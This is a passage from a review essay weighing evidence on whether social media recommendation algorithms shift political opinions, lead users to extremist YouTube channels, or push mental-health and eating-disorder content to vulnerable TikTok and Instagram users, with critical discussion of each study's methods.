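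The best-known trials took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, in cooperation with their owner, Meta. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, studied more than 20,000 users on each platform and randomly moved some of them to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language and more content from moderate friends. Yet their polarisation, political knowledge and other main attitudes did not change significantly. The trial was large enough to detect an average change in affective polarisation as small as about 0.03 standard deviations.

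Related experiments in the same project removed reshared posts or political advertisements, or reduced content from like-minded sources. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of earlier work that these experiments also found no effect on polarisation.

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues tested video recommendations on a site they built to resemble YouTube. They recruited 8,883 Americans across four studies. In the first three, each participant watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more, each time from four suggestions taken from YouTube's own recommendations. For some participants, three of the four suggestions took the same side as the video they had just watched, while the rest saw an even balance.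 Sessions lasted an average of 23 minutes.

The one-sided suggestions changed what people watched. Compared with balanced suggestions, they raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by six percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. Opinions hardly moved. The only two significant effects were in the third study. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), conservatives became more conservative by 0.03, and moderates whose first video was conservative moved in the same direction by 0.05.

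The fourth study tested the rabbit hole idea directly. Participants watched an assigned series of videos about the minimum wage that either grew more extreme or stayed at the same level. The increasing extremity had no detectable effect on their opinions. Moderates' opinions did respond to which side the videos supported, so the study could detect persuasion.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

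Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found a clear effect on opinions by testing what happens when the algorithm is switched on, which the Meta experiments had not done. In the summer of 2023 they paid active American users of X to keep either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could study the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off. The final survey had 4,965 respondents.

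The table gives the effects in standard deviations. For political opinions, positive values mean a conservative shift, or a pro-Kremlin shift on Ukraine.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06* |
| Policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04* |
| Objection to investigations of Donald Trump | +0.08 | 0.00* |
| Views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01* |
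| All policy and news opinions combined | +0.12 | +0.02* |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00* | 0.00* |

An asterisk marks an effect that is not statistically significant.

Among people switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one, 25.2% considered the investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The effects came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

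X's algorithm showed both political groups more conservative content than the chronological feed did. Among the political posts shown to Democrats, the conservative share rose from 5.4% to 9.3%. The experiment therefore measured more than the effect of feeding people their own interests. Its results show that a ranking can change people's opinions, but they don't show that people's own clicks can lead them to new ones.

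Gauthier and colleagues infer that the change outlasted the algorithm, partly from the last column of the table. If switching the algorithm off had reversed its effect, opinions overall should have moved by about −0.12, but after seven weeks the estimate was +0.02. This evidence is indirect, because they did not switch the algorithm on, switch it off again and then ask the same people what they thought.

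They also found a way the effect could persist. People who switched to the algorithmic feed were more likely to follow conservative accounts, at 11.7% compared with 8.0%. Following an account also puts its posts in the chronological feed. The researchers calculated that these people's chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off will therefore still see some of what it introduced. In the sleep-reminder experiment, the platform's estimate of the user could preserve the effect in a similar way. Both the followed accounts and the estimate can keep what a person sees different for weeks, even if their views or tastes would otherwise have returned to what they were.

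The effects of switching the algorithmic feed on and off are hard to compare because people who had chosen the chronological feed differed from those who had left X on its default setting, and may have been easier to influence. Adjusting for age, education and other measured characteristics did not remove the difference in results, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured traits could explain it. The group used to test the effect of switching the algorithmic feed on was also fairly small, at about 1,200 people, and compliance with the assigned feed was mostly self-reported.

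### Are the effects small, or were the trials too short?

The null results may mean that recommendations have little effect on beliefs, since a feed is one influence among many, including family, work and television. The fourth study on a YouTube-like platform supports this reading, because even a forced sequence of increasingly extreme videos did not shift people's views more than a steady sequence did.

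The other reading is that the trials could not have detected the harm people fear. Some changed participants' exposure only slightly. In the first three YouTube-like studies, participants chose at most four videos after the opening one, so a difference of six percentage points for liberals amounts to about a quarter of a video, and 12 points for conservatives to about half a video. That would probably not have changed many minds about gun control. Many participants in the Meta trials had used an algorithmic feed for years, so three months without it tested whether any earlier influence would wear off. The results from X suggest that earlier influence may persist.

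If influence builds up slowly, longer trials should find larger effects. Stray and colleagues provide some evidence on this. They used a browser extension to alter the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 users for up to six months around the 2024 election. They tested five rankings, four intended to reduce polarisation and one to increase people's knowledge of the news. On average, the five rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap on the thermometer by about 1.5 degrees. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment that altered X feeds for ten days and moved the same gap by 2.1 degrees.

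So the six-month trial did not find a larger effect than the ten-day one. The comparison is rough because the rankings differed, the extension used by Stray and colleagues worked only on computers and did not change phone feeds, and only 3,739 people answered the final survey. But the comparison does not support the idea that small effects add up steadily month after month. Stray and colleagues point out that the gap between the parties has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades, so their 1.5-degree effect still undid the equivalent of two and a half years' growth.

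Longer trials would not necessarily reveal a strong effect on a few people. If a feed moved three users out of 100 by one standard deviation and did not affect the other 97, the average would shift by 0.03 standard deviations, about the smallest change the Meta experiments could detect. Measuring the spread of the answers instead of the average would hardly help, since the standard deviation would grow by only about 1.4%.

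Researchers can look for such a minority by comparing subgroups, but only if they know which trait makes people susceptible and have measured it. Liu and colleagues compared people by age, education, political interest and YouTube use and found no differences, but these comparisons could have missed an effect limited to people with a recent bereavement or a long-held grievance. The same limit applies to the studies of well-being by Gauthier and colleagues and by Stray and colleagues, neither of which found a significant average effect. Liu and colleagues also had trouble finding enough people for sessions of about half an hour, and suspect that their sample was close to the largest anyone can currently recruit for such a study.

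## Do recommendations lead people to extremist material?

The best-known claim that recommendations draw people into extremism came from the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci. Her New York Times essay *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer* (2018) described watching Donald Trump's rallies on YouTube during the 2016 election campaign to check some quotations. YouTube soon began to recommend and play white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial videos. She then opened a second account to watch Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders, and YouTube was soon showing it conspiracy theories about the attacks of 11 September 2001. She also found that videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons.

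Tufekci argued that YouTube recommends ever more extreme videos because they keep people watching, which is a claim about exposure. The essay also suggests that viewers' tastes adjust, like those of diners whose restaurant keeps serving sweeter and fattier food, which would be preference drift. Tufekci's evidence was an exercise with two YouTube accounts and a Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that YouTube often recommended far-right or far-left videos to people who watched fairly mainstream news. In a Fortune report, *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, Morris (2018) called Tufekci's exercise unscientific. Two accounts can show that YouTube sometimes recommends increasingly extreme videos, but not how many people watch them or how the videos affect those people.

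### What commenters can reveal

In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) looked for signs that users moved toward more extreme channels. They collected more than 72 million comments on 330,925 videos from 349 channels, which they sorted into four groups. "Alt-right" channels promoted ideas such as a white ethnostate. "Alt-lite" channels rejected white supremacy but often entertained ideas associated with it. "Intellectual Dark Web" channels discussed subjects such as race and IQ without necessarily endorsing extreme views. Large media channels served as a comparison.

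The team took accounts that had commented on only one kind of channel and checked whether those accounts later commented on Alt-right videos. The table shows the accounts from 2017 that the team found commenting again in 2018.

| Commented in 2017 only on | Accounts found again in 2018 | Share that commented on Alt-right videos |
|---|---|---|
| Alt-lite channels | 352,938 | 12.5% |
| Intellectual Dark Web channels | 206,053 | 6.9% |
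| Media channels | 214,600 | 3.6% |

Roughly 40% of the people who commented on Alt-right content in 2018 had earlier commented only on content from the two milder groups. Most were probably not objecting to it, since a manual check of 900 comments on the three political groups' content found only five critical ones.

These figures show that many people came to Alt-right channels through milder ones, but not why. Alt-right videos received about 127,000 comments in 2015 and 2.7 million in 2018, so a person whose views had stayed the same had far more to comment on by the end. People also moved in the other direction. Of the accounts that commented only on Alt-right videos in 2017 and that the team found again, 45% commented on Alt-lite videos the next year. Some of this is to be expected because Alt-lite channels had a much larger audience, but movement in both directions makes a crossing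 between the two groups weak evidence of a one-way pipeline. Commenters may also differ from the many viewers who never comment.

To test the recommender itself, the team collected more than two million recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated a user who clicked on them at random. Starting from an Alt-lite channel, the simulated user found an Alt-right channel within five steps about 4% of the time when following suggested channels, but about 0.05% of the time when following suggested videos. The recommendations were not personalised, so the simulation left out the effect of viewing history. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues call their results strong evidence of radicalisation among YouTube users, but say they cannot determine what caused it.

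### Four years of browsing

Comment data leave out people who watch without commenting. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) used the desktop browsing records of 309,813 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019, which included more than 21 million video views. In a typical month, about one user in 2,000 watched mainly far-right channels. The number of these viewers fell slightly after 2016, but far-right channels' share of all viewing time rose from 0.17% to 0.30%.

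Recommendations did not appear to be driving this viewing. If they were, far-right videos should often follow other videos and become more common as a session goes on. About 36% of far-right views came straight after another YouTube video and 41% came from a page outside YouTube. For mainstream left-leaning channels, 40% of views came straight after another video. Far-right videos were no more frequent late in a session than early, and they were less frequent in long sessions than in short ones. Members of the far-right group were also three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right websites, so their interest was not confined to YouTube.

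The recommender's possible share of far-right views is somewhat larger than 36%, because YouTube's homepage, which also consists largely of recommendations, accounted for another 8%. The test of sessions could not detect escalation in the four-fifths of sessions that contained a single video, and a change that took six months would not show up within a single session. The records also left out recommendations that people saw and ignored.

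### Who reaches extremist channels?

*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) used a browser extension to record both what 1,181 Americans watched and what YouTube recommended to them from July to December 2020. The team compiled lists of 290 extremist channels, many of them white supremacist, and 322 "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised.

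1.7% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent watching alternative channels, and 0.6%, or about seven people, accounted for 80% of the time spent watching extremist ones.

Many of the participants had answered questions in 2018 about their attitudes to women and racial minorities. Hostility to women was the best predictor of viewing. The researchers' model predicted 0.4 minutes a week on alternative channels for someone with the lowest hostility score and 383 minutes for someone with the highest. For extremist channels, the figures were 0.08 and 51 minutes. Racial resentment also predicted viewing, but not after the model accounted for hostility to women. These attitudes cannot result from what people watched in 2020, but could partly result from what people had watched before 2018.

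Most of the views came from subscribers to the channel being watched, who accounted for 61% of views of alternative channels and 55% of views of extremist ones. Counting people who subscribed to any channel of the same type, the shares were 93% and 85%. Links from outside YouTube led to about half of the views, but they also led to 42% of the views of mainstream media channels, so they are less distinctive than the paper's title suggests. The links differed more in which sites they were on. For instance, 9.3% of views of extremist channels followed a visit to an alternative social network such as Gab or 4chan.

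Chen and colleagues then counted rabbit holes, adding one condition at a time.

| Condition | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| It led to a more extreme type of channel than the last video | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person did not subscribe to the new channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
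| The person subscribed to no channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

If only moves to extremist channels count, the last row falls to 0.002% of visits and 1.0% of participants.

For people already watching extremist videos on YouTube, 54% of the suggestions beside those videos led to another extremist or alternative video. Such videos made up an even larger share, 74%, of the suggestions that viewers followed, so both YouTube's recommendations and viewers' own choices contributed to further viewing of this material.

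### How did they come to subscribe?

Chen and colleagues treat a subscription as a sign of the user's own demand. But a person may have subscribed after a recommendation introduced them to the channel, perhaps years before the study began. As Liu and colleagues point out, such data do not rule out that recommendations first exposed people to extreme content.

An internal finding from Facebook suggests that recommendations can play a large role in leading people to extremist groups. In a 2016 presentation, which the Wall Street Journal reported on in May 2020, a Facebook researcher said that 64% of all joins to extremist groups were due to the company's recommendation tools, such as "Groups You Should Join". Joining a group resembles subscribing to a channel, because the group's posts can then appear in the member's feed.

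Some of the 64% of joins would have happened without the tools, because some people would have searched for the groups themselves. The figure is also hard to interpret without the equivalent for non-extremist groups, such as gardening groups. If recommendations produced 64% of joins to those as well, the tools were promoting groups in general, not extremism in particular. Either way, a study that began after people had joined through recommendations would have recorded them as willing members.

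### Bots that copy a real person

To separate a user's choices from the recommender's influence, researchers need to know what the same person would have watched under a different rule. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, approximated this with automated accounts that began as copies of real viewers. The experiment worked as follows:

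1. The researchers selected 125 viewing histories from a panel of Americans. Far-right channels featured heavily in the news viewing of 93 of them, and the other 32 were centrist.
2. Four bots watched the same 60 videos from one history, in the same order, so that YouTube had the same information about each of them.
3. One bot, the control, went on to watch the next 60 videos that the real person had watched.
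4. The other three stopped copying and chose 60 videos from YouTube's recommendations. One always took the top suggestion beside the current video, one took a random suggestion from that sidebar, and one took a random video from the homepage.

The researchers scored each channel from left to right, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.08, and calculated:

user preference = average score of the control's videos − average score of the other bot's videos

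Under all three rules, the real person watched more right-wing material than the recommendations alone would have supplied. The gap was small for centrists and grew by 0.002 to 0.003 for each far-right video in the first 60, so 30 such videos would widen it by roughly one standard deviation. The gap did not change as the bots continued, which is evidence against a gradual slide into extreme material. An experiment with far-left viewers produced similar results.

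This is the strongest evidence that YouTube's recommender now moderates what heavy partisan viewers see, but the experiment compares a person's actual viewing with complete reliance on the recommender, rather than with a version of YouTube that has no recommender. The control's videos came from someone who already used YouTube with its recommendations, so what the researchers call user preference may include tastes that earlier recommendations helped to form. The bots also chose videos by a fixed rule or at random, whereas a person who wants extreme videos can pick the only extreme one from a mostly moderate list, as the participants in Chen and colleagues' study tended to do.

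The team also measured how quickly the recommender adjusts when someone's taste moderates. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after roughly 30 to 40 more videos, and a far-right history four times as long made no difference. The homepage's average score became moderate after about 30 videos, but a few far-right videos still appeared there after 90, and the decline was more gradual for bots with the longer history. The bots switched completely and never relapsed, whereas someone who is trying to give up such videos may still find them on the homepage when opening YouTube, and clicking on one could slow the adjustment.

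### What 100,000 test accounts met

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) reported a less reassuring result in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. They trained 100,000 accounts, each on 100 videos from one of five political positions, and then followed the suggested next video from each account for up to 20 steps.

The accounts were mostly recommended videos from their own side, but these videos barely became more extreme. On a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), the average same-side video moved from 0.77 to 0.79 for the very-right accounts and from −0.75 to −0.79 for the very-left accounts. The share of recommendations from channels listed as problematic rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, then declined. About 36% of all accounts were recommended videos from at least one of these channels.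 Among centrist accounts, the figure was 32%.

The low rate and the high total are compatible. If one recommendation in 50 leads to a listed channel and each step is independent, the chance of reaching at least one in 20 steps is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. But the list is so broad that it includes religious conservative and socialist channels as well as white nationalist and QAnon ones, so the 36% overstates how many accounts reached channels that most people would call extremist.

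The results also differ from those of the counterfactual bots because the researchers made different comparisons. Haroon and colleagues compared later recommendations with earlier ones, while Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared recommendations with a real person's next choices. An account can get twice as many problematic recommendations as before and still be shown milder videos overall than the person it imitates chose to watch.

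### The amplification paradox

Audits find that YouTube favours extreme videos, yet viewing records show that few people reach them through recommendations. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) offers an explanation based on a simulation with 600 users and 600 items. The items belong to five political topics, and the far-left and far-right items appeal strongly to only a few users. The recommender suggests items that users with similar histories have chosen.

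The researchers define amplification in terms of what each item is worth to the user, which they call its utility:

relative utility of a topic = total utility of its items ÷ total utility of all items

A recommender amplifies a topic if the topic's share of what the user consumes is larger than its relative utility. For example, if left-wing items have a relative utility of 25% but make up 50% of what the user consumes, the recommender has amplified them.

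In one simulation, users chose at random from 20 recommendations, much as a test account might. For users who began with a single far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% over 20 steps. In another simulation, users were more likely to choose items they valued. Centrist users then rarely saw or chose extreme items, and no group consumed more extreme items than their relative value to that group would predict. Most people ignore items they don't value, and the recommender learns from what similar users choose. The mechanism depends on how few people like a topic rather than on its politics, and the researchers suggest it would apply equally to a niche topic such as Japanese carpentry.

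Suppose, using invented numbers, that four of the 20 recommended videos are extreme. A bot that chooses at random picks an extreme video 20% of the time. A viewer who values each extreme video a tenth as much as each of the others picks one with probability 0.4 ÷ 16.4, or 2.4%. An audit using the bot would therefore find a much higher rate than this viewer's records would, even though the recommender was the same. But a viewer who values each extreme video five times as much as each of the others would pick one with probability 20 ÷ 36, or 56%.

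Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare their model to an existence proof because it shows that a simple mechanism could produce both findings, but not that it does so on YouTube. The model assumes that users' tastes never change, which rules out the preference drift that Tufekci feared. Its definition of amplification also has the problem of revealed preference. If a person with a grievance values angry videos highly, a feed full of them does not count as amplified, even if the person would be better off without it.

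### Do the older findings still apply?

In 2019 YouTube changed its recommender to reduce the spread of "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. YouTube said the changes halved the watch time that recommendations brought to borderline content and harmful misinformation, and cut it by 70% for recommendations from channels the viewer did not subscribe to. Chen and colleagues note that nobody had independently checked these claims against behavioural data. If the lower figure is right, recommendations had previously produced about twice as much of this viewing, so Tufekci's description may have fit the YouTube of 2016 better than the current one.

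The study by Chen and colleagues and the counterfactual bot experiment both came after the changes. The four-year browsing study mostly covers the period before them and also found no increase within sessions, so the changes probably don't explain all of the disagreement. Researchers can't test the old system to find out, because it no longer exists. Chen and colleagues add that the most susceptible viewers may already have been radicalised by 2019.

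Findings about other feeds can also go out of date, as Mosnar and colleagues found when they tried to reproduce earlier audits of TikTok. In the 2025 part of Pecher and colleagues' audit, TikTok treated conspiracy theories very differently from party politics. The table shows how many videos on each topic reached its eight assigned accounts over 15 days.

| Topic | Videos shown |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 |
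| Vaccination | 126 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| US politics | 5,117 |

Flat-earth videos increased at first, until cooking began to dominate after about five days. In the politics accounts' feeds, politics and cooking together rose to roughly 60% to 80% of the videos, and cooking never overtook politics. The accounts watched and liked cooking videos whenever they appeared, which gave TikTok a popular alternative to recommend. A person preoccupied with a single subject may not give it such an alternative. Accounts that favoured one political side continued to get mostly videos from that side, with no drift over time. However, the researchers recorded which side a video took but not how extreme it was.

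Other recent audits also measured something milder than extremism. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* reports that recommendations moved quickly from the South China Sea dispute and Taiwan's election to entertainment, and that longer viewing led to a more sustained shift. In 323 experiments reported in *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and Aldahoul, 2025), Republican accounts got about 11.8% more recommendations from their own side than Democratic accounts did. During the same election, right-leaning authors on X gained the most exposure to people who did not follow them, according to a summary in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*. A lean towards one major party is poor evidence about whether recommendations lead people to extremist material such as white supremacist channels.

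### A small average and a susceptible few

In the study by Chen and colleagues, 1.0% of participants followed a recommendation to an extremist channel without subscribing to any. Hosseinmardi and colleagues put YouTube's American audience at more than 250 million, so 1% would be about 2.5 million people. This is a rough extrapolation from about a dozen participants, and following one recommendation does not make someone an extremist. But if one in a thousand of those people eventually adopted extremist ideas, that would be 2,500 people, or one user in 100,000. A study with 1,181 participants would have about a 1% chance of including even one of them.

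Researchers can also start with people whose views have changed and look back at what they watched. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (Chandio and Nithyanand, 2026) surveyed 1,100 American adults in August 2021 and again a year later about their willingness to support illegal or violent action over issues such as abortion and immigration. It classed 158 people as having become more extreme because their change in willingness was more than one standard deviation above the average. About 16% of people exceed that cut-off in any bell-shaped distribution, so this number cannot show how common radicalisation is.

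Only 52 of the 158 had watched enough YouTube to be included in the analysis. Compared with 286 people whose views had stayed stable, they watched videos with 6.8% more angry language and 13% more language of grievance. However, their exposure to both fell over the year in which their views became more extreme, whereas a steadily escalating feed would have increased it. They may have sought out angry videos because of views they were already forming. The people who make the videos may also be part of the loop. Changes in what channels produced mostly came before changes in what audiences watched, but for anger in the more extreme group, each appeared to influence the other.

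The same recommendation can affect people very differently. In the example with 20 recommended videos, suppose the platform cuts the number of extreme ones from four to one. The chance that the uninterested viewer picks an extreme video falls from 2.4% to 0.5%, which would barely change an average. For the viewer who values extreme videos five times as much as other videos, the chance falls from 56% to 21%.

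## What do feeds show to people who are already in distress?

Nobody can tell in advance which few viewers an extremist video will persuade. Depression and eating disorders are easier to study because doctors can diagnose them and many people know they have them. Researchers can therefore compare the feeds of people who are ill with those of people who are well, or run test accounts that behave as a depressed person might.

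### Two kinds of search and three ways of watching

Jamie and colleagues, at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested whether TikTok treats someone who is looking for help differently from someone who is expressing distress. They ran 30 new accounts in the first week of January 2026. On the first day, half of the accounts searched for "I feel depressed and lonely" and "why do I feel so lonely and empty?", and the other half searched for "depression help" and "mental health advice". Each account watched seven videos after each search and made no more searches after that day.

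The accounts then scrolled through 40 For You videos a day for seven days. For the accounts that had to react to what they saw, a language model examined a screenshot of each video and decided whether it concerned mental health. The decision took several seconds, so even a skipped video got about seven seconds of viewing. Each account followed one of three styles:

- Engaged accounts watched mental-health videos for another 25 seconds and skipped everything else.
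- Avoidant accounts skipped mental-health videos and watched everything else for another 25 seconds.
- Passive accounts watched every video for six to eight seconds.

No account liked a video or followed a creator, so the styles differed only in watch time. The team collected 8,727 videos and used the model to label the mental-health ones. Potentially supportive videos offered professional advice, coping strategies or crisis services, while potentially harmful ones might encourage dangerous behaviour, spread misinformation or deepen distress.

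| Viewing style | First-day searches | Mental-health share of all videos | Potentially harmful share of all videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged | Distress | 45.3% | 27.2% |
| Engaged | Help | 45.4% | 17.8% |
| Passive | Distress | 20.2% | 18.9% |
| Passive | Help | 16.3% | 13.0% |
| Avoidant | Distress | 12.6% | 11.7% |
| Avoidant | Help | 10.9% | 8.8% |

How an account watched mattered far more than what it had searched for. All six groups started with a similar share of mental-health videos on the first day. The share then rose for several days in the engaged accounts before levelling off, while in the others it dropped sharply on the second day and stayed low.

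Jamie and colleagues conclude that TikTok treats distress and help-seeking as broadly the same interest. The amount of mental-health content the accounts received supports this, but the mix does not. Engaged accounts that had searched for help got more supportive videos than harmful ones, while engaged accounts that had expressed distress got more harmful videos than supportive ones. The audit also gave TikTok little information for telling the two kinds of account apart, because they behaved identically after the first day. The engaged ones lingered on every mental-health video, whether it offered good advice or bad. A person looking for help might skip the bad advice, but the audit did not test whether TikTok would respond to that.

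### How far to trust the labels

A human annotator checked the model's labels on 100 videos. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of flagged videos that were correct with the share of relevant videos that were flagged, was 77% for mental-health videos, 65% for potentially harmful ones and 64% for potentially supportive ones. Jamie and colleagues argue that labelling errors should affect all the groups about equally, so comparisons between the groups should still hold.

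This is reasonable for the gap between 45% and 11%, but less so for the low figures themselves. In the sample, the model missed no mental-health videos, but only 63% of those it flagged really concerned mental health. Those percentages would fit 12 correct flags out of 19, in which case the model wrongly flagged seven of the other 88 videos, or 8%. If it made the same mistake throughout, with t as the true share:

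measured share = t + 0.08 × (1 − t)

The measured share would then be 8% even for a feed with no mental-health videos. The true share would be about 3% to 5% for the avoidant accounts and 41% for the engaged ones. The contrast between viewing styles would be stronger than published, but the finding that avoidance never removes all mental-health videos from the feed would be less certain.

Jamie and colleagues interpret the videos that remained as a lasting effect of a single day's searches. But every account made those searches, so the audit cannot show how much mental-health content TikTok would have recommended without them.

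The most common types of potentially harmful video were unfounded self-diagnosis and "toxic positivity", cheerful advice that dismisses real illness. Videos about suicide and self-harm were slightly less common. The harm figures need more caution because the paper's appendix gives a second set for the For You feed alone. For the engaged accounts that had searched for help, the second figure is 42.9% instead of 17.8%. Both cannot be right, since the feed supplied about 40 of every 42 videos. The lower figure fits better with the finding that these accounts got more supportive videos than harmful ones. Mental-health videos of all kinds made up only 45.4% of the total, so a harmful share of 42.9% would leave little room for supportive ones.

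### Accounts posing as teenagers

Journalists and campaigners had run similar tests earlier. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal used more than 100 automated TikTok accounts. One of them engaged with posts about depression, and Bloomberg reports that within 36 minutes its feed was 93% sad videos. In 2023 Amnesty International and its partners ran more than 30 automated accounts posing as 13-year-olds in Kenya and the United States. After five or six hours, almost half of the videos shown to accounts with an interest in mental health were about that subject and potentially harmful, about ten times as many as on accounts without that interest.

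Amnesty repeated the exercise in France in 2025 with three accounts that its researchers operated by hand. Two received videos expressing suicidal thoughts within 45 minutes. Three accounts are very few, and Amnesty is campaigning for changes to TikTok. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026), which draws on both Amnesty studies, notes that TikTok has repeatedly disputed such findings, pointing to its rules and user tools. The European Commission nevertheless reached a preliminary view similar to Amnesty's in November 2026.

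TikTok's staff had noticed the same pattern. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) describes internal documents that became public through American lawsuits. One employee followed several accounts that posted sad content and reported falling into a "negative" filter bubble within 20 minutes. The employee had been in good spirits but said the experience made them sadder.

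These tests all show that a feed can turn sad quickly, but their percentages are not comparable, because "sad" and "mental-health" are different categories and each team decided for itself what counted. The drop from 93% in 2021 to 45% in 2026 therefore does not show that TikTok's feed has become safer.

Telling TikTok that a user is a child may do little to reduce the harmful content they see. For *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025), Jamie and colleagues registered 20 accounts in Italy, ten with a stated age of 13 and ten just over 18, and collected more than 7,000 videos in four days. They found that the two groups saw harmful content at nearly the same rate. Some of the protections also depended on language. TikTok sometimes blocked the search term "alcohol" for the younger accounts, but still returned results for the Italian word "alcol".

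### The feeds of people with eating disorders

*Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024) analysed the feeds of real users rather than scripted test accounts. The study included 42 people with eating disorders, about three-quarters of whom had anorexia, and 49 people without. Over one month TikTok delivered 1.03 million videos to these 91 people, about 375 a day each. The table shows how much more likely TikTok was to deliver four kinds of video to the group with eating disorders.

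| Type of video | Difference from the group without eating disorders |
|---|---|
| Appearance | +146% |
| Dieting | +335% |
| Exercise | +142% |
| Promoting eating disorders | +4,343% |

An increase of 335% means more than four times as many, and an increase of 4,343% means about 44 times as many. The 4,343% figure is the least stable because videos that promote eating disorders are rare in most people's feeds, so a few more or fewer in the comparison group would change the ratio greatly.

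In *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, a review of the field, Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain (2026) explain that participants with eating disorders were only slightly more likely than the others to engage actively with dieting videos but much more likely to receive them. The difference in delivery remained after the researchers took likes into account. They suspect that TikTok was responding to passive signals such as watch time.

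That is an inference by elimination, and searches and follows could also have played a part, but the arithmetic from the sad-video example makes it plausible. If someone watches dieting videos only 10% longer than other videos, the odds of getting one are more than four times as high after 16 updates. The audit by Jamie and colleagues also supports this explanation, because its engaged accounts changed their feeds without pressing anything.

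Reuters reported in October 2025 on an internal Meta study that made a similar comparison on Instagram. During the 2023–24 school year, Meta's researchers asked 1,149 teenagers how often they had felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, then examined a sample of what each had seen over three months. For the 223 who often felt bad, 10.5% of the sampled content was "eating disorder adjacent", a category that included posts judging body types, compared with 3.3% for the other teenagers. Material on mature themes, risky behaviour, cruelty and suffering made up 27% of what the 223 saw and 13.6% of what the others saw.

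Instagram's rules allow most of this content, and Meta's tools for finding rule-breaking posts missed 98.5% of what the researchers considered sensitive. Meta responded that the study showed its commitment to improving its products, and that it had since halved the amount of age-restricted content teenagers saw on Instagram.

### Which came first?

If someone with an eating disorder has a feed full of dieting videos, the videos may have made the illness worse. Or the illness may have made the person linger on the videos, so that the recommender supplied more. Something else, such as bullying about weight, may have led to both. The illness and the feed can also intensify each other in a feedback loop, so there may be no single answer to which came first.

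Comparing two groups at one point in time cannot separate these possibilities. Meta's researchers acknowledged this about their study and noted that teenagers who felt bad might have been seeking the material out. Their survey question created another problem because it sorted teenagers by how they felt after using Instagram, so teenagers upset by the posts were more likely to end up in the group that saw more of them. Griffiths and colleagues sorted people by illness, which avoids that problem but still doesn't show the direction of causation.

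Random assignment can establish the direction of causation, at least over a few minutes. In Blackburn and Hogg's *#ForYou?* (2024), young women watched either TikTok videos that promoted disordered eating or neutral ones. Both groups became less satisfied with their bodies, so only the difference between them is evidence about the content. Satisfaction fell further among the women who saw the harmful videos, and they also came to accept conventional beauty standards more strongly. Blackburn and Hogg ran the experiment online and could not control what else participants had seen that day. They do not know how long the change lasted.

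A brief dip in body satisfaction is also much less serious than an eating disorder, and researchers can't ethically assign people with eating disorders to watch harmful videos for weeks. They can instead follow people over time, as did two TikTok studies discussed in the 2026 review by Griffiths and colleagues. Maes and Vandenbosch surveyed 229 Belgian girls three times over about nine months and found no significant effect of TikTok use on later body image, or of body image on later use, but their sample was only large enough to detect a strong effect. Strickland and colleagues followed 252 female students for nine weeks. Those who began with more disordered eating later engaged more with videos about restrictive eating, and both the engagement and the symptoms increased over time.

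The second result suggests that illness leads to viewing, but the analysis did not separate changes within one person from lasting differences between people. If some students always have worse symptoms and always watch more dieting videos, one measure will predict the other even if neither affects the other. Researchers would need repeated records of both the feed and the symptoms to tell whether a particular student gets worse in the weeks after her feed changes.

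### Chase Nasca's account

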